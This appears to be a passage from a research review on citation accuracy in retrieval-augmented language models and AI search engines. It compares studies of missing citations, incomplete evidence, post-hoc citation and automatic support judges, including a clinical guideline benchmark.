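YouChat's low recall pulls the average down a long way; the other three average 65%. Its precision was much closer to the others', which suggests that its low recall came mostly from missing citations, and Liu and colleagues confirm that its answers often lacked them. For the other three, the table does not separate recall lost to missing citations from recall lost to incomplete evidence. Recall also varied by question type, averaging 63.4% on Google searches with a short factual answer but 44.3% on the essay questions.

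Engines that stayed closer to the wording of their sources tended to have higher precision, but the more precise engines were rated less useful. Both patterns are based on only four engines, but one answer shows how they can arise. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution from its sources. The statements were supported by their citations but did not answer the question.

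### Testing an automatic judge against experts

The reliability of automatic scores depends on the accuracy of the judge. Gao and colleagues compared TRUE with human judges and found that it agreed with them 85.1% of the time on recall and 77.6% on precision. Average scores were also close. For ChatGPT's answers to one set of factual questions, automatic recall was 75.3% and human recall was 74.7%. When the system generated four answers and kept the one with the highest automatic recall, the automatic score rose to 83.9%, but the human score rose only to 79.3%. Choosing answers this way evidently favours answers that TRUE overrates as well as those with better citations.

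All the systems in this check had the passages available as they wrote, so it did not show how well the judge works on evidence retrieved after writing. *EXPERTQA* covers both cases. Malaviya and colleagues gave the same judge, TRUE, only claims that experts had called cite-worthy and fully supported, so a judge that agreed with the experts would have accepted all of them. TRUE accepted 69% and 78% of the claims from the two retrieve-and-read systems, but only 28% and 24% of those from the two post-hoc systems.

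Such a judge could badly distort a comparison. Suppose the evidence fully supported 80% of cited claims in both orders. If the judge accepted 78% of those supported claims for retrieve-and-read and 24% for post-hoc attribution, and accepted no other claims, it would report support rates of 62% and 19%, a difference due entirely to the judge.

Malaviya and colleagues then fine-tuned the judge (trained it further) on some of the experts' labels. The table shows its results claim by claim, so the starting figures differ slightly from those above. The judge's recall is the share of expert-supported claims that it accepted, and its precision is the share of its accepted claims that experts had called supported.

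| System | Recall before | Recall after | Precision before | Precision after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve-and-read, Sphere | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Retrieve-and-read, Google | 0.74 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Post-hoc, Sphere | 0.28 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Post-hoc, Google | 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.77 |

After fine-tuning, the gap in recall almost disappeared, but the judge may have learned mainly to accept more claims. The evidence fully supported about 80% of the *EXPERTQA* claims that *MiniCheck* reused. If the proportion was similar here, a judge that accepted every claim would have a recall of 1 and a precision of about 0.8. The fine-tuned judge was hardly better than that for the post-hoc systems.

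One explanation for the original gap is that the judge is more likely to accept claims that stay close to the wording of their source, as retrieve-and-read claims tend to do. A claim written from memory may express the same fact in different words. Shortening the evidence could add to this effect. TRUE can process only 512 tokens at once, so Malaviya and colleagues cut longer texts to the two sentences that best matched the claim. Two sentences may be enough to support a close paraphrase but not a claim whose support is spread over a page.

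Bing Chat's results don't fully fit this explanation. In Liu and colleagues' audit, its sentences were the closest to their sources, but TRUE accepted only 32% of the Bing Chat claims that experts had judged supported. This may be because Bing Chat often combined several sources in one sentence, which Malaviya and colleagues identify as a common cause of TRUE's errors. But they found such sentences common under retrieve-and-read too, so this probably doesn't explain why TRUE performed worst on post-hoc evidence.

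The experts may instead have filled gaps in the evidence from their own knowledge. For example, one claim from a post-hoc system was that baking soda or calcium carbonate raises the pH of acidic water. The evidence was a passage about swimming pools, which explained that acids and alkalis change the pH and that baking soda and soda ash raise it, but did not mention calcium carbonate. The expert labeled the claim fully supported, but the judge rejected it. A reader can verify the claim from this passage only by already knowing that calcium carbonate is an alkali. If experts often filled such gaps in post-hoc evidence, the judge was right to reject some of the claims, and post-hoc attribution left more incomplete evidence than the experts' labels suggest.

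Fine-tuning doesn't show which of the two explanations is right, because the judge could have learned either to recognise paraphrases or to be as generous as the experts. A better test would be to reword the retrieve-and-read claims without changing their meaning. If the judge then rejected many more of them, wording would be the likely cause. Researchers could also ask people outside each field to judge the disputed post-hoc claims from the evidence alone.

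Training an automatic judge on citations with known gaps makes it stricter. For *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT write citations from a database of linked facts. To create partial support, they deleted a fact that the answer needed. In one example, the answer says that Heath Ledger plays Patrick in *10 Things I Hate About You*, but the citation states only that he stars in the film. They tested 25 automatic judges, most of them general language models. Without fine-tuning, all did poorly at recognising partial support. After fine-tuning, most of the language models had F1 scores above 90% in every category. A judge trained this way should reject the claim about calcium carbonate, whereas one trained on the labels in *EXPERTQA* should accept it.

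## Why a model leaves claims uncited when it writes from retrieved text

The retrieve-and-read systems in *EXPERTQA* left 18% of cite-worthy claims uncited, although Malaviya and colleagues had told the model to cite every statement. The model may have written some claims from memory, with no passage to cite. Some sentences may only have summed up earlier ones. The model may also have learned different criteria from people's for what needs a citation, or followed the required format poorly. Later studies provide some evidence on each of these possible causes, though mostly from models other than GPT-4.

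### How a model writes a citation

In the Elsby bridge example, the retrieve-and-read answer gave the weight limit without citing the council's notice, even though the notice was in the context. To produce such an answer, a program first joins the instructions, the numbered passages and the question into one text. The model calculates how likely each possible token is to come next, and the program picks one and adds it to the text. This process repeats with the longer text until the answer ends.

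Suppose the answer so far ends with "It cannot carry lorries over 12 tonnes". An opening square bracket would start a citation, and a full stop would end the sentence without one. If the program picks the bracket, the model goes on to choose a passage number in the same way. If it picks the full stop, the next sentence begins, and in ordinary generation the model never goes back to add what it left out. (Some formats put the citation after the full stop. The bracket then competes with the first word of the next sentence.)

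Instructing a model to cite every statement makes a citation more likely but does not guarantee it, and the more claims an answer contains, the more likely it is that at least one lacks a citation. If each claim had an independent 82% chance of being cited, only 37% of answers with five cite-worthy claims would have citations for all five.

Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, studied this choice between the bracket and the full stop inside one small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They asked it questions with one-fact answers, such as the capital of Uganda. Each question came once with a document that contained the answer and once with an unrelated document of similar structure. The instructions were to cite the document only if it was relevant. The researchers then copied some of the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output, from one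 run into the other. They scored each change as

(patched − unrelated) / (relevant − unrelated),

where each term is the model's preference for the bracket over the full stop. "Patched" is the preference after copying activations from the relevant run into the unrelated one. A score of 0 means that the copied activations made no difference, and 1 means that they fully restored the citation.

Many parts of the model contributed to whether it cited a claim, and citing seemed to need most of them at once. Disrupting one important part could remove more than 60% of the citing behaviour, but restoring one part usually brought back only 10% to 30%.

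The model's decision whether to cite depended in large part on whether the same name appeared in both the document and the question, as "Uganda" did. The model's internal representation of the answer, "Kampala", mattered less than van Dort and Heuss had expected. They suggest that the model may decide whether to cite through a process that runs alongside answering, rather than as a result of having used the document. But they did not trace how the model produced its answers, so they could not check how far the two processes overlap.

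One study examined cases where the model had a relevant document but did not cite it. Multiplying the output of the parts of the model that favoured citing by 1.2 restored over 90% of the missing citations and hardly changed the answers, so the model evidently could have cited the document in these cases. The same change did much less for questions that needed several documents, raising the share of answers that cited exactly the right ones from 0.1% to 2.4%.

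If other models also rely on matching names, they could take a fact from a passage and fail to cite that passage because it uses a different name for its subject. For example, the council's notice might refer to the Elsby bridge only as "the Mill Lane crossing". Van Dort and Heuss did not test this.

### How closely models follow the retrieved text

According to Malaviya and colleagues, retrieve-and-read systems have a stronger inductive bias to use the retrieved evidence. Part of this bias comes from the design, since the model's context includes the passages and instructions to use them. Researchers can test how strong the bias is by putting false information in the passages and checking whether the model repeats it.

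In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested whether models took claims from the retrieved passages or from memory. They used 800 factual questions and six open models, five of them from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. They found a number, usually a date, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked the question again. A model that gave the false number had used the passages, and one that repeated the original had used its memory. They discarded answers that gave neither number. At first they forgot to change the passage titles, so a passage that gave the year as 2029 could still be titled "2016 Summer Olympics". Correcting this roughly halved the share of claims that seemed to come from memory.

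After the correction, between 1.2% and 15.7% of claims came from memory, depending on the model. The models followed the altered passages even when they could produce the original number from memory. Qwen2.5-7B could give the original number for 220 of the claims without any passages, but it followed the altered passages for 191 of those claims (87%).

The strength of this bias varied with the setup. Qwen2.5-7B relied on memory for 4.6% of claims when the false date was two to five years off, and for 16.3% when it was more than a century off. This share also rose from 5.4% to 12.6% when the prompt contained four worked examples instead of none. Within the Qwen family, larger models generally used memory more. In about a quarter of cases, the largest of them, with 14 billion parameters, gave the number from the passage but added that the source appeared to be wrong. Abbas and colleagues counted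 these answers as following the passages, whereas the people who checked their labels often attributed them to memory.

Other tests also give mixed results. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, put common misconceptions into the context as a worst case, and the accuracy of a standard retrieve-and-read system fell to 15.0%. But *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) reports that when the model could answer correctly without any context, a plain system gave a wrong answer for only 20% of wrong contexts. *Seeing through the Conflict* (2026) reports that models sometimes favour memory and sometimes the context. The kind of false information matters. A model may accept a wrong date repeated in every passage more readily than a wrong answer to a question it knows well.

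The bias therefore occurs in many settings, but retrieve-and-read does not always produce it. It may help explain the more complete evidence in *EXPERTQA*, but not the missing citations.

### Claims from memory

If models left out citations mainly when they wrote from memory, claims from memory should have far fewer citations than claims from the passages. Abbas and colleagues counted both:

| Model | Claims from memory with a citation | Claims from passages with a citation |
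|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 of 6 (17%) | 58 of 491 (12%) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 12 of 27 (44%) | 206 of 388 (53%) |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 of 38 (95%) | 392 of 417 (94%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35 of 35 (100%) | 373 of 390 (96%) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50 of 56 (89%) | 209 of 224 (93%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66 of 70 (94%) | 362 of 371 (98%) |

The four larger models cited both kinds of claim at nearly the same rate. Together they left 78 of these claims uncited, and 66 of the 78 had followed the passages. Most of the missing citations in this test were therefore for claims that had a source in the context. (The table leaves out answers in which a model objected to its source.)

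But the test covered only facts that the retrieved passages originally contained. Even after the change, a model writing from memory had a passage on the right subject to cite, though the number in that passage was now different. When no passage mentions the subject, the model has nothing relevant to cite, which may be why GPT-4 left more claims uncited in *EXPERTQA* with passages from Sphere than with Google results.

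Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *CiteEval*, roughly estimate how often a sentence has nothing to cite. Annotators read 1,200 answers by four models, each written from ten retrieved passages, and decided where every sentence came from. They traced 87.0% of sentences to the passages, 9.3% to earlier sentences of the same answer, 3.1% to the model's memory and 0.6% to the user's question. The annotators agreed closely, but they could see only the text, so they would have attributed a fact in a passage to that passage even if the model had also remembered it. The 3.1% therefore covers only facts that were missing from the passages, which a model cannot properly cite.

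In a larger set of questions, the same four models left an average of about 21% of sentences uncited. Roughly 13% of sentences came from somewhere other than the passages. Even if the models cited none of those, about 8% of all sentences would have come from the passages and still had no citation. This is an estimate, because the two sets of questions were not the same. It suggests that a lack of sources explains much, but not all, of what these models left uncited.

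### Sentences that build on earlier ones

Sentences based on the rest of the answer were three times as common as sentences from memory. In one example from Xu and colleagues, the model concludes that an Oreo without its filling has 21.6 calories. It calculated this from figures it had just given, so no passage contains it. Other examples draw a logical conclusion or state what information is needed next.

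Xu and colleagues treat such sentences as needing no citation, since the retrieved passages do not contain them. A reader may disagree, because checking the Oreo figure requires the calorie counts behind it. If the sentences that give those counts have citations, the reader can find them a line or two away. But the claim has no source if a reader sees the conclusion alone or a study scores each sentence separately.

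Summaries cause the same problem. Recaps were among the uncited text in the 2026 clinical test by Zhang, Chen and colleagues. A summary can also come first, like the uncited opening sentence of the *EXPERTQA* answer about illegally obtained evidence. A model may leave a sentence uncited because it serves as an introduction or conclusion, even when that sentence makes the answer's most important claim.

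### What models have learned to cite

A model learns to write from text in which many sentences have no citation. This was true even of the scientific papers that Wright and Augenstein studied. The model could therefore learn that most sentences have no citation, and which kinds tend to have one. Instructions and later training can change these habits but may not fully remove them.

Ando and Harada compared models' citation habits with people's preferences in *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*. They took 6,000 Wikipedia sentences that editors had tagged for problems such as vague wording, doubtful claims, jargon or unsourced medical information. They sorted the tags into eight groups and paired sentences from different groups. For each pair, a person chose which sentence needed a citation more. After removing pairs with broken text, the researchers gave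 11 models the same task on the remaining 2,596 pairs.

People chose medical sentences over every other group, most often over vague ones (75.9% of the time). The models agreed with people on about 60% of pairs. Agreement ranged from 50.0% for Llama 1B, which is no better than guessing, to 62.7% for DeepSeek. Most of the stronger models agreed with people more often on medical sentences than on other groups.

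The models' choices differed systematically from people's. The table shows how often people and four of the models chose each of three kinds of sentence when it appeared in a pair.

| Kind of sentence | People | Llama 70B | Mistral Small | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged "citation needed" by Wikipedia editors | 58.7% | 74.8% | 64.5% | 68.6% | 70.1% |
| Contains a number | 61.9% | 57.7% | 48.0% | 61.6% | 61.0% |
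| Contains a person's name | 51.7% | 41.3% | 43.9% | 48.5% | 51.2% |

All the models except Llama 1B chose the "citation needed" sentences more often than people did. Ando and Harada think the models picked this up from Wikipedia text in their training data, which is plausible, but they did not test it. All 11 models chose sentences with numbers or names less often than people did. The largest gaps were about 14 percentage points for numbers (Mistral Small, 22.6% below the human rate) and about 10 points for names (Llama 70B, 20.1% below). GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 chose sentences with numbers almost as often as people did. People chose sentences with names only slightly more than half the time, so their own preference for citing names was weak.

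The agreement of about 60% is also hard to interpret because only one person judged each pair. If two people agreed on only 65% of pairs, for example, the best models would be nearly as good as a second person.

Ando and Harada then trained five models on about half of the pairs with direct preference optimisation, which makes a model more likely to give the answers people preferred. On the other half, agreement rose by 11.8% for Llama 1B, 9.1% for Llama 3B and 9.7% for Mistral Large. It fell by 0.2% for Mistral Small and by 1.6% for Llama 70B, which had been one of the best at the start. The training helped the weakest models most. These changes are relative too, so the 11.8% gain for Llama 1B means going from about 50% agreement to about 56%.

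The study tested which of two sentences models chose as more in need of a citation, but it did not test how they cite in real answers. A model that ranks one sentence below another might still cite both, especially if it is instructed to cite everything. The results therefore show that models' preferences differ from people's, but not how many missing citations those preferences cause. Researchers could check whether models that underrate the need to cite numbers also leave more sentences with numbers uncited when the retrieved passages contain the source.

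### Following the format

In Abbas and colleagues' test, the two smallest models left about half or more of their claims uncited, whether the claims came from memory or from the passages. These models seem to have had trouble with the format itself.

Larger models can have this trouble too, depending on the prompt. Three studies used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and got very different results. Xu and colleagues told it to put citations in brackets at the end of sentences, and it left 95% of its sentences uncited. Abbas and colleagues found that models of this kind largely ignored the citation format when prompted as chatbots, so they showed Qwen two worked examples and had it continue the text. It cited at least 96% of the claims they checked. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan did prompt it as a chatbot, but they spelled out the rules and included a short sample,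 and 82% of its answers followed the format throughout. The other 18% were not all missing citations, since an answer also failed if a sentence had two.

Training a model to find correct answers doesn't necessarily make it better at following the citation format. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model, mainly by rewarding correct final answers. The agents followed the format in 77%, 85% and 88% of their answers. Leaving out a citation did not reduce an agent's reward during training. Khan and Bhuyan had also turned off the agents' searching, which may have made the task unfamiliar.

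Long answers make it harder to keep to the format. The original model broke it in 9% of its answers on one set of questions and in 30% on another, where the answers were longer. Some increase is expected because a longer answer has more sentences that can go wrong. Xu and colleagues found that the share of uncited sentences also rises with length, with a correlation of 0.679, which the number of sentences alone cannot explain. One possible reason is that a model tends to continue the pattern of the text so far, so after two or three uncited sentences it is more likely to write another. The correlation may also reflect differences between models, because the three models that wrote the longest answers also left the largest shares of sentences uncited.

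Two of those three were LongCite models, which their developers had fine-tuned to answer questions with citations, but they still left about 44% of their sentences uncited. Xu and colleagues point out that LongCite's scoring method gives full marks to any sentence that needs no citation, which raises the scores of long answers with many such sentences.

GPT-4 used the citation format correctly for most claims in *EXPERTQA*, so a poor grasp of the format is a less likely explanation for its missing citations. Most of the newer models in the clinical test cited over 90% of their claims. Strong models' remaining omissions are more likely to come from summaries, gaps in the retrieved passages and lapses in long answers than from generally misunderstanding the instruction.

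### Citations chosen after the sentence

In retrieve-and-read, the model searches before it writes, but it usually still adds each citation after the claim it supports. Because the claim is already in its context, the model can cite the passage that best matches it, whether or not it used that passage to write the claim. This is a form of post-hoc attribution in which the search is limited to the passages already in the context.

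A model that already knows Berlin is the capital of Germany may write so from memory and then cite a passage that agrees. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025) calls this post-rationalisation. The paper defines a citation as correct if the document supports the claim, and as faithful if the document also helped cause the model to make the claim. The Berlin citation is correct but unfaithful, and it looks the same as one from a model that took the fact from the passage.

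Researchers tested Command-R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere had trained to answer from retrieved documents. In its standard procedure, the model first predicts which documents are relevant and which it will cite. It then writes the answer without citations, and finally writes it again with them.

The researchers took a short phrase that the model had cited and added it to a document that did not support the claim. In one case, the model had correctly answered that Carl Weathers played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*. The researchers added "Carl Weathers" to the end of a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. When they asked again, the model cited the Nixon passage along with its two original sources.

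They repeated this with three kinds of document and counted only cases in which the original phrase reappeared in the new answer:

- **Random documents:** the model cited the altered document in 116 of 936 cases (12%).
- **Documents it had judged relevant but not cited:** 273 of 476 cases (57%).
- **Documents it had cited for something else:** 290 of 525 cases (55%).

Wallat and colleagues checked whether the altered documents contained enough information to justify the citations by giving the model only the altered document and asking the question again. The model produced the original phrase in 14% to 21% of cases, compared with 30% to 43% when it had only documents it had originally cited. Most of the altered documents therefore probably did not contain the claim. But the figure for the original documents is oddly low, which suggests that the model's answers were unstable in general.

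Khan and Bhuyan's reproduction is a reason for caution about the two higher figures. In their nearest equivalent to the 57% test, which used any retrieved passage that the answer had not cited, their smaller model cited the altered passage in only 2.9% to 14.8% of cases. Part of the difference may come from the choice of passages, since their model did not first judge which ones were relevant. The citation rules also differed. Command-R+ cited about three documents per statement, so it could add the altered one to a list. The smaller model could cite only one passage per sentence, so the altered passage had to replace the original source.

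For documents already cited elsewhere in the answer, the effect of adding words depends on which citations the researchers count. If a citation anywhere in the new answer counts, the citation rate without added words is 100%, because the test selects documents that the model already cites. Adding words lowered that rate to between 79% and 90%. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations for the claim in question, the added words raised the rate by 11 to 20 percentage points. Wallat and colleagues also looked at citations for the particular phrase, but they did not run a comparison without the added words.

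Khan and Bhuyan also mention another possible explanation for such results. The altered passage does contain the model's words, so a model told to answer only from the passages might cite it to follow that instruction. The citation would still be poor, because a reader who opens the Nixon passage will find the name "Carl Weathers" but nothing about *Rocky*.

Wallat and colleagues argue that a claim from memory should have no citation, or should name the model's memory as its source. By that standard, some missing citations are appropriate. But the models that Abbas and colleagues tested did not reserve their citations for claims from the retrieved passages, so a reader cannot tell whether a claim came from a passage or from memory by checking whether it has a citation. Abbas and colleagues also tried to tell the two kinds of claim apart with an entailment judge, but it did no better than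 chance.

Matching words after the answer is written can also put citations in the wrong part of a sentence. Wallat and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how long Gabby was in a coma in *The Choice*. The answer has two citations for the word "novel" and three for the title, but none for "three months", which is what the user asked for. A model that relies on matching names, as van Dort and Heuss describe, could easily produce such an answer, because the title appears in both the question and the passages.

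## Why a model cites only part of the evidence it used

In *EXPERTQA*, incomplete evidence was more common when the search came after the writing. But a model can also give incomplete evidence when all the sources are in its input, by citing too few of the documents its answer depends on or quoting too little of the right one. In a 2026 test of clinical answers, strong models gave incomplete evidence far more often than they left claims uncited.

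### Right answers with too few sources

*Citation Failure*, by Buchmann and Gurevych, gives the example of a model asked when a coup took place in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The model has several documents from a web search, including one that states that Kinshasa is the capital and another that reports a coup in Kinshasa on 28 March 2004. A reader needs both documents to check the answer.

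If the model answers "1960", no citation can help, because none of the documents supports that date. Buchmann and Gurevych call this response failure. If it correctly answers "28 March 2004" but does not cite the document about the capital, the evidence is incomplete, which they call citation failure.

Earlier studies mostly scored answer correctness and citation quality together, so a model that often answered wrongly got a low citation score even if it cited well whenever it was right. Buchmann and Gurevych's benchmark, CiteControl, separates the two by scoring citations only on questions the model answered correctly. It uses four sets of questions. RepliQA and BoolQ-M questions need only one document. RepliQA answers are short phrases that appear word for word in a paragraph, while BoolQ-M answers are "yes" or "no". MuSiQue questions, like the Kinshasa question, need a chain of two to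 four facts from different Wikipedia paragraphs. NeoQA questions need two articles from a collection of invented news. Some require a chain of facts, and others ask how much time passed between two events.

Each question came with about 20 documents, most of them irrelevant. The researchers already knew which ones each answer needed, so they did not need an entailment judge. They showed 18 models three worked examples per set and asked them to cite the documents needed to check the answer. The score was recall, the average share of the needed documents that a model cited. Only a model's first citations counted, up to one more than the number needed, so it could not score well by citing everything.

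| Model | RepliQA (one document) | BoolQ-M (one document) | MuSiQue (two to four) | NeoQA (two) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 41.4 | 44.6 | 14.1 | 8.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.6 | 99.3 | 54.3 | 61.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 99.8 | 99.9 | 76.1 | 81.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 99.6 | 100 | 74.2 | 91.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 100 | 87.0 | 93.8 |

When one document was enough, every model with at least 3 billion parameters scored above 95. Abbas and colleagues found something similar for single facts. When their four larger models took a number from the passages and cited a passage for it, the cited passage contained that number in 86% to nearly 100% of cases.

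All the models did worse when they had to combine facts from several documents. GPT-5.2 had the highest average score on MuSiQue, 87.0, but its citations were less complete than that score suggests. About 30% of its correct answers (504 of roughly 1,660) failed to cite at least one document that a reader would need. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share was about 83%.

In van Dort and Heuss's test, the same model correctly answered 55% of the questions that needed several documents, but cited exactly the right documents for only 0.1% of them. The 0.1% probably understates how well the model cited, because it excludes partly right answers and citations in the wrong format, such as "from Document 1". Still, the gap suggests that the model finds an answer more easily than it cites all the evidence the answer is based on.

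### Which documents go missing

Nearly all the incomplete answers on MuSiQue had some citations. When GPT-5.2 left out a needed document, it gave one citation too few on average, and about 89% of the citations it gave were right. Most other models had similar results, falling short by 1 to 1.5 citations. On NeoQA, wrong citations were a bigger part of the problem. In its failed cases, Qwen3-8B gave almost the right number of citations, but only 58% of them pointed to a needed article.

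The models were most likely to cite the document that contained the answer, and much less likely to cite documents earlier in the chain. For the Kinshasa question, a typical model would cite the report of the coup, which gives the date, and leave out the document that identifies the capital. A reader who doesn't know the capital couldn't tell whether the report is about the right city.

Models can cite a document that does not contain the words of the answer. They did so almost perfectly on BoolQ-M, where the answer was "yes" or "no". They seem to omit such a document when another needed document does contain those words. In NeoQA's questions about time spans, each article gives one of the two dates and neither contains the answer, such as "28 days". Most models cited the two articles more completely for these questions than for the chains, where one article does contain the answer. Buchmann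 and Gurevych suggest that models are drawn to cite the article that contains the answer and neglect the other one.

Some of the difference may arise because a question about a time span names both events, which makes it obvious that two articles are needed. In a chain, the model has to identify an intermediate fact that it relied on. Word overlap probably doesn't explain the difference, since the neglected articles shared about 71% of the question's words, compared with 67% for the articles on time spans.

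The result also complicates van Dort and Heuss's finding that the decision to cite depends on names shared by the question and the document. The Kinshasa question mentions the Congo, so shared names should favour the document about the capital, but models tend to omit that document. Perhaps shared names affect whether a model cites at all and the words of the answer affect which document it cites, though neither study tested this.

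A model may also omit the document about the capital because it learned the fact in training, in which case it hasn't left out evidence that it used. Buchmann and Gurevych expected this kind of knowledge to make citations worse, but on MuSiQue, models cited more completely on questions that they could also answer without any documents. Those questions may have been easier, but the result doesn't suggest that knowledge from training was the main reason documents went uncited.

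Models may also end their answers too early, after citing only their highest-confidence document. Most models' first citations were their most accurate, and accuracy fell after that, although the GPT models stayed accurate throughout. Getting a model to continue risks adding wrong citations, since models that came closer to the right number of citations also tended to cite more wrong documents.

A search after writing can find some of the documents that a model fails to cite. The researchers took Llama-3.1-8B's correct answers on MuSiQue and gave each answer and its question to a retriever called Dragon. Dragon found 71.8% of the needed documents among those the model had read, while the model had cited 54.3%. For Qwen3-32B, the retriever did slightly worse than the model, with 73.8% against 76.1%. The comparison favours the retriever, because it always returned one more document than the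 answer needed, while the models had to decide how many to cite. The retriever also had the question, unlike the post-hoc searches in *EXPERTQA*.

The order of the documents may matter too. In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026) asked two open models to answer biomedical questions using about five documents per question. The first two documents received 81.8% of the citations, about twice the 40% that an even spread would give them. Unless those documents were much more relevant, the models were neglecting evidence because it came later in the input.

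Yeginbergen and colleagues also had the models copy out the passage that supported each claim. The models were much better at finding the right document than the right passage. On questions from *EXPERTQA*, Qwen3-8B scored 56 out of 100 for documents and 6 for passages, while Gemma-3-12B scored 42 for documents and 16 for passages. The passage scores are probably too low, since they measure how closely the wording matches a reference passage, and a different passage might support the claim equally well.

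### Quotations in clinical answers

The answers in CiteControl were only a few words long. Zhang and colleagues tested full-sentence answers in medicine, where a poorly supported detail could affect someone's treatment. GPT-4o-mini wrote 222 questions from 74 sections of four American guidelines on high blood pressure, cholesterol, diabetes and the prevention of heart disease. For each section, it wrote one question that asked for a fact, one about a particular patient, and one about how to discuss the subject with a patient.

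For each question, a language model used short summaries to choose the relevant guideline sections. It found the section the question was based on about 92% of the time. All 14 models in the test received the same sections from a single run of this step, so differences in retrieval cannot explain why some models did better than others.

The prompt asked for an answer of two or three short sentences, based only on the sections provided. After every claim, the model had to name a section and copy a short quotation from it. The scoring then had several steps:

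1. A program split the answer into sentences, and a language model picked out those that made a clinical claim.
2. The program checked whether each claim had a citation. A citation counted only for the nearest claim before it.
3. It checked that each quotation appeared in the cited section, allowing for small differences such as capital letters.
4. Another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, judged whether the quotations supported every point in the claim. It saw the question for context, but nothing else from the guidelines.

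The table shows nine of the 14 models. Coverage here counts only claims with a genuine quotation.

| Model | Claims | Coverage, c | Support rate, s | Fully supported share, v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 568 | 99.1% | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 536 | 98.3% | 76.9% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 612 | 100.0% | 73.5% | 73.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 535 | 97.6% | 73.8% | 72.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 658 | 98.0% | 37.8% | 37.1% |
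| Claude Sonnet 5 | 657 | 94.5% | 38.5% | 36.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 661 | 97.9% | 33.8% | 33.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 345 | 56.5% | 44.1% | 24.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 570 | 36.3% | 36.2% | 13.2% |

Claude Opus 5 gave genuine quotations for 645 of its 658 claims, so c = 645/658 = 0.980. The quotations fully supported 244 of those 645 claims, so s = 244/645 = 0.378. The product of c and s is v = 244/658 = 0.371.

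Opus 5 gave incomplete evidence for 401 claims and lacked a genuine quotation for only 13. The quotations partly supported 399 of the 401 claims and contradicted none. GPT-5.4 had the same imbalance, with incomplete evidence for 122 claims and no genuine quotation for 9. Model size doesn't explain the gap between the two, because GPT-5-mini did better than both.

Eleven of the 14 models gave genuine quotations for over 90% of their claims. The exceptions were three smaller models, GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GLM-4.7-Flash, which each had different problems with the format. GPT-4.1-mini tended to put all its citations at the end of the answer. Its coverage before the check for genuine quotations rose from 49.6% to 86.3% when a citation could count for up to five claims before it. The same change raised Opus 5's coverage only from 98.0% to 98.3%. Haiku 4.5 often altered the wording of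 its quotations, and only 69% of them passed the check. GLM-4.7-Flash sometimes gave no citations at all.

### What the quotations left out

In one answer, Opus 5 recommended telling a patient about low-dose aspirin, 81 mg a day from the 12th week of pregnancy, to reduce her risk of preeclampsia. The quotation it cited supported the drug, the dose and the purpose but did not mention the 12th week, so a clinician who read only the quotation could not confirm when to start the aspirin.

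Zhang and colleagues call this an unsupported addition, meaning that the claim contains a point the quotation does not mention. Such additions made up 347 of Opus 5's 401 cases of incomplete evidence. In another 40, the claim was stronger than the quotation, for example when the guideline called a treatment reasonable and the model wrote that the patient should have it. In the remaining 14, the model either extended a recommendation to a wider group of patients or presented an association as a cause.

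Longer sentences leave more room for additions. The table shows the support rate by claim length, with the number of claims in brackets.

| Length of claim | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25 words | 59.3% (108) | 81.0% (195) |
| 25 to 34 words | 42.6% (202) | 76.4% (178) |
| 35 words or more | 28.1% (335) | 72.1% (154) |

Sentence length accounts for roughly a sixth of the 39-point gap in support rate between Opus 5 and GPT-5.4. Opus 5 wrote more than half of its quoted claims in sentences of at least 35 words, compared with 29% for GPT-5.4. If Opus 5 had written the same mix of short and long sentences as GPT-5.4, but kept its own support rate at each length, its overall rate would have been about 45% instead of 38%. Its support rate was also lower than GPT-5.4's at every sentence length.

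The amount of quoted text doesn't explain the rest. Opus 5's claims averaged 242 characters, and each had an average of 1.62 quotations of 176 characters, or about 1.2 characters of quotation per character of claim. Gemini 3.8 Flash had almost the same ratio, but its support rate was 73.5%, nearly twice Opus 5's. Opus 5 seems to have chosen quotations that covered the main point of a sentence but not its details, while Gemini either chose better quotations or wrote sentences that stayed closer to them.

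### Evidence the models had read but not quoted

A point missing from the quotation might still be in the guideline. For each claim with an unsupported addition, Zhang and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash the question, the claim and all the sections the model had read. They asked it to copy passages that together supported the whole claim. A program then checked that the passages were genuine.

For Opus 5, this search found evidence for 316 of 345 claims. With the 244 that already had full support, the total is 560 of 658, or 85.1%. The same search raised GPT-5.4 from 75.6% to 92.7%, which reduced the gap between the two models from 38 points to about 8. Kimi K3 rose from 33.1% to 88.4%. The strong models therefore differed mostly in what they quoted, since their sections contained support for most of what they wrote.

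Smaller models gained less, and GPT-4.1-mini reached only 29.3%. It did not necessarily invent the rest, because the search covered only claims that already had partial support and excluded those with no genuine quotation.

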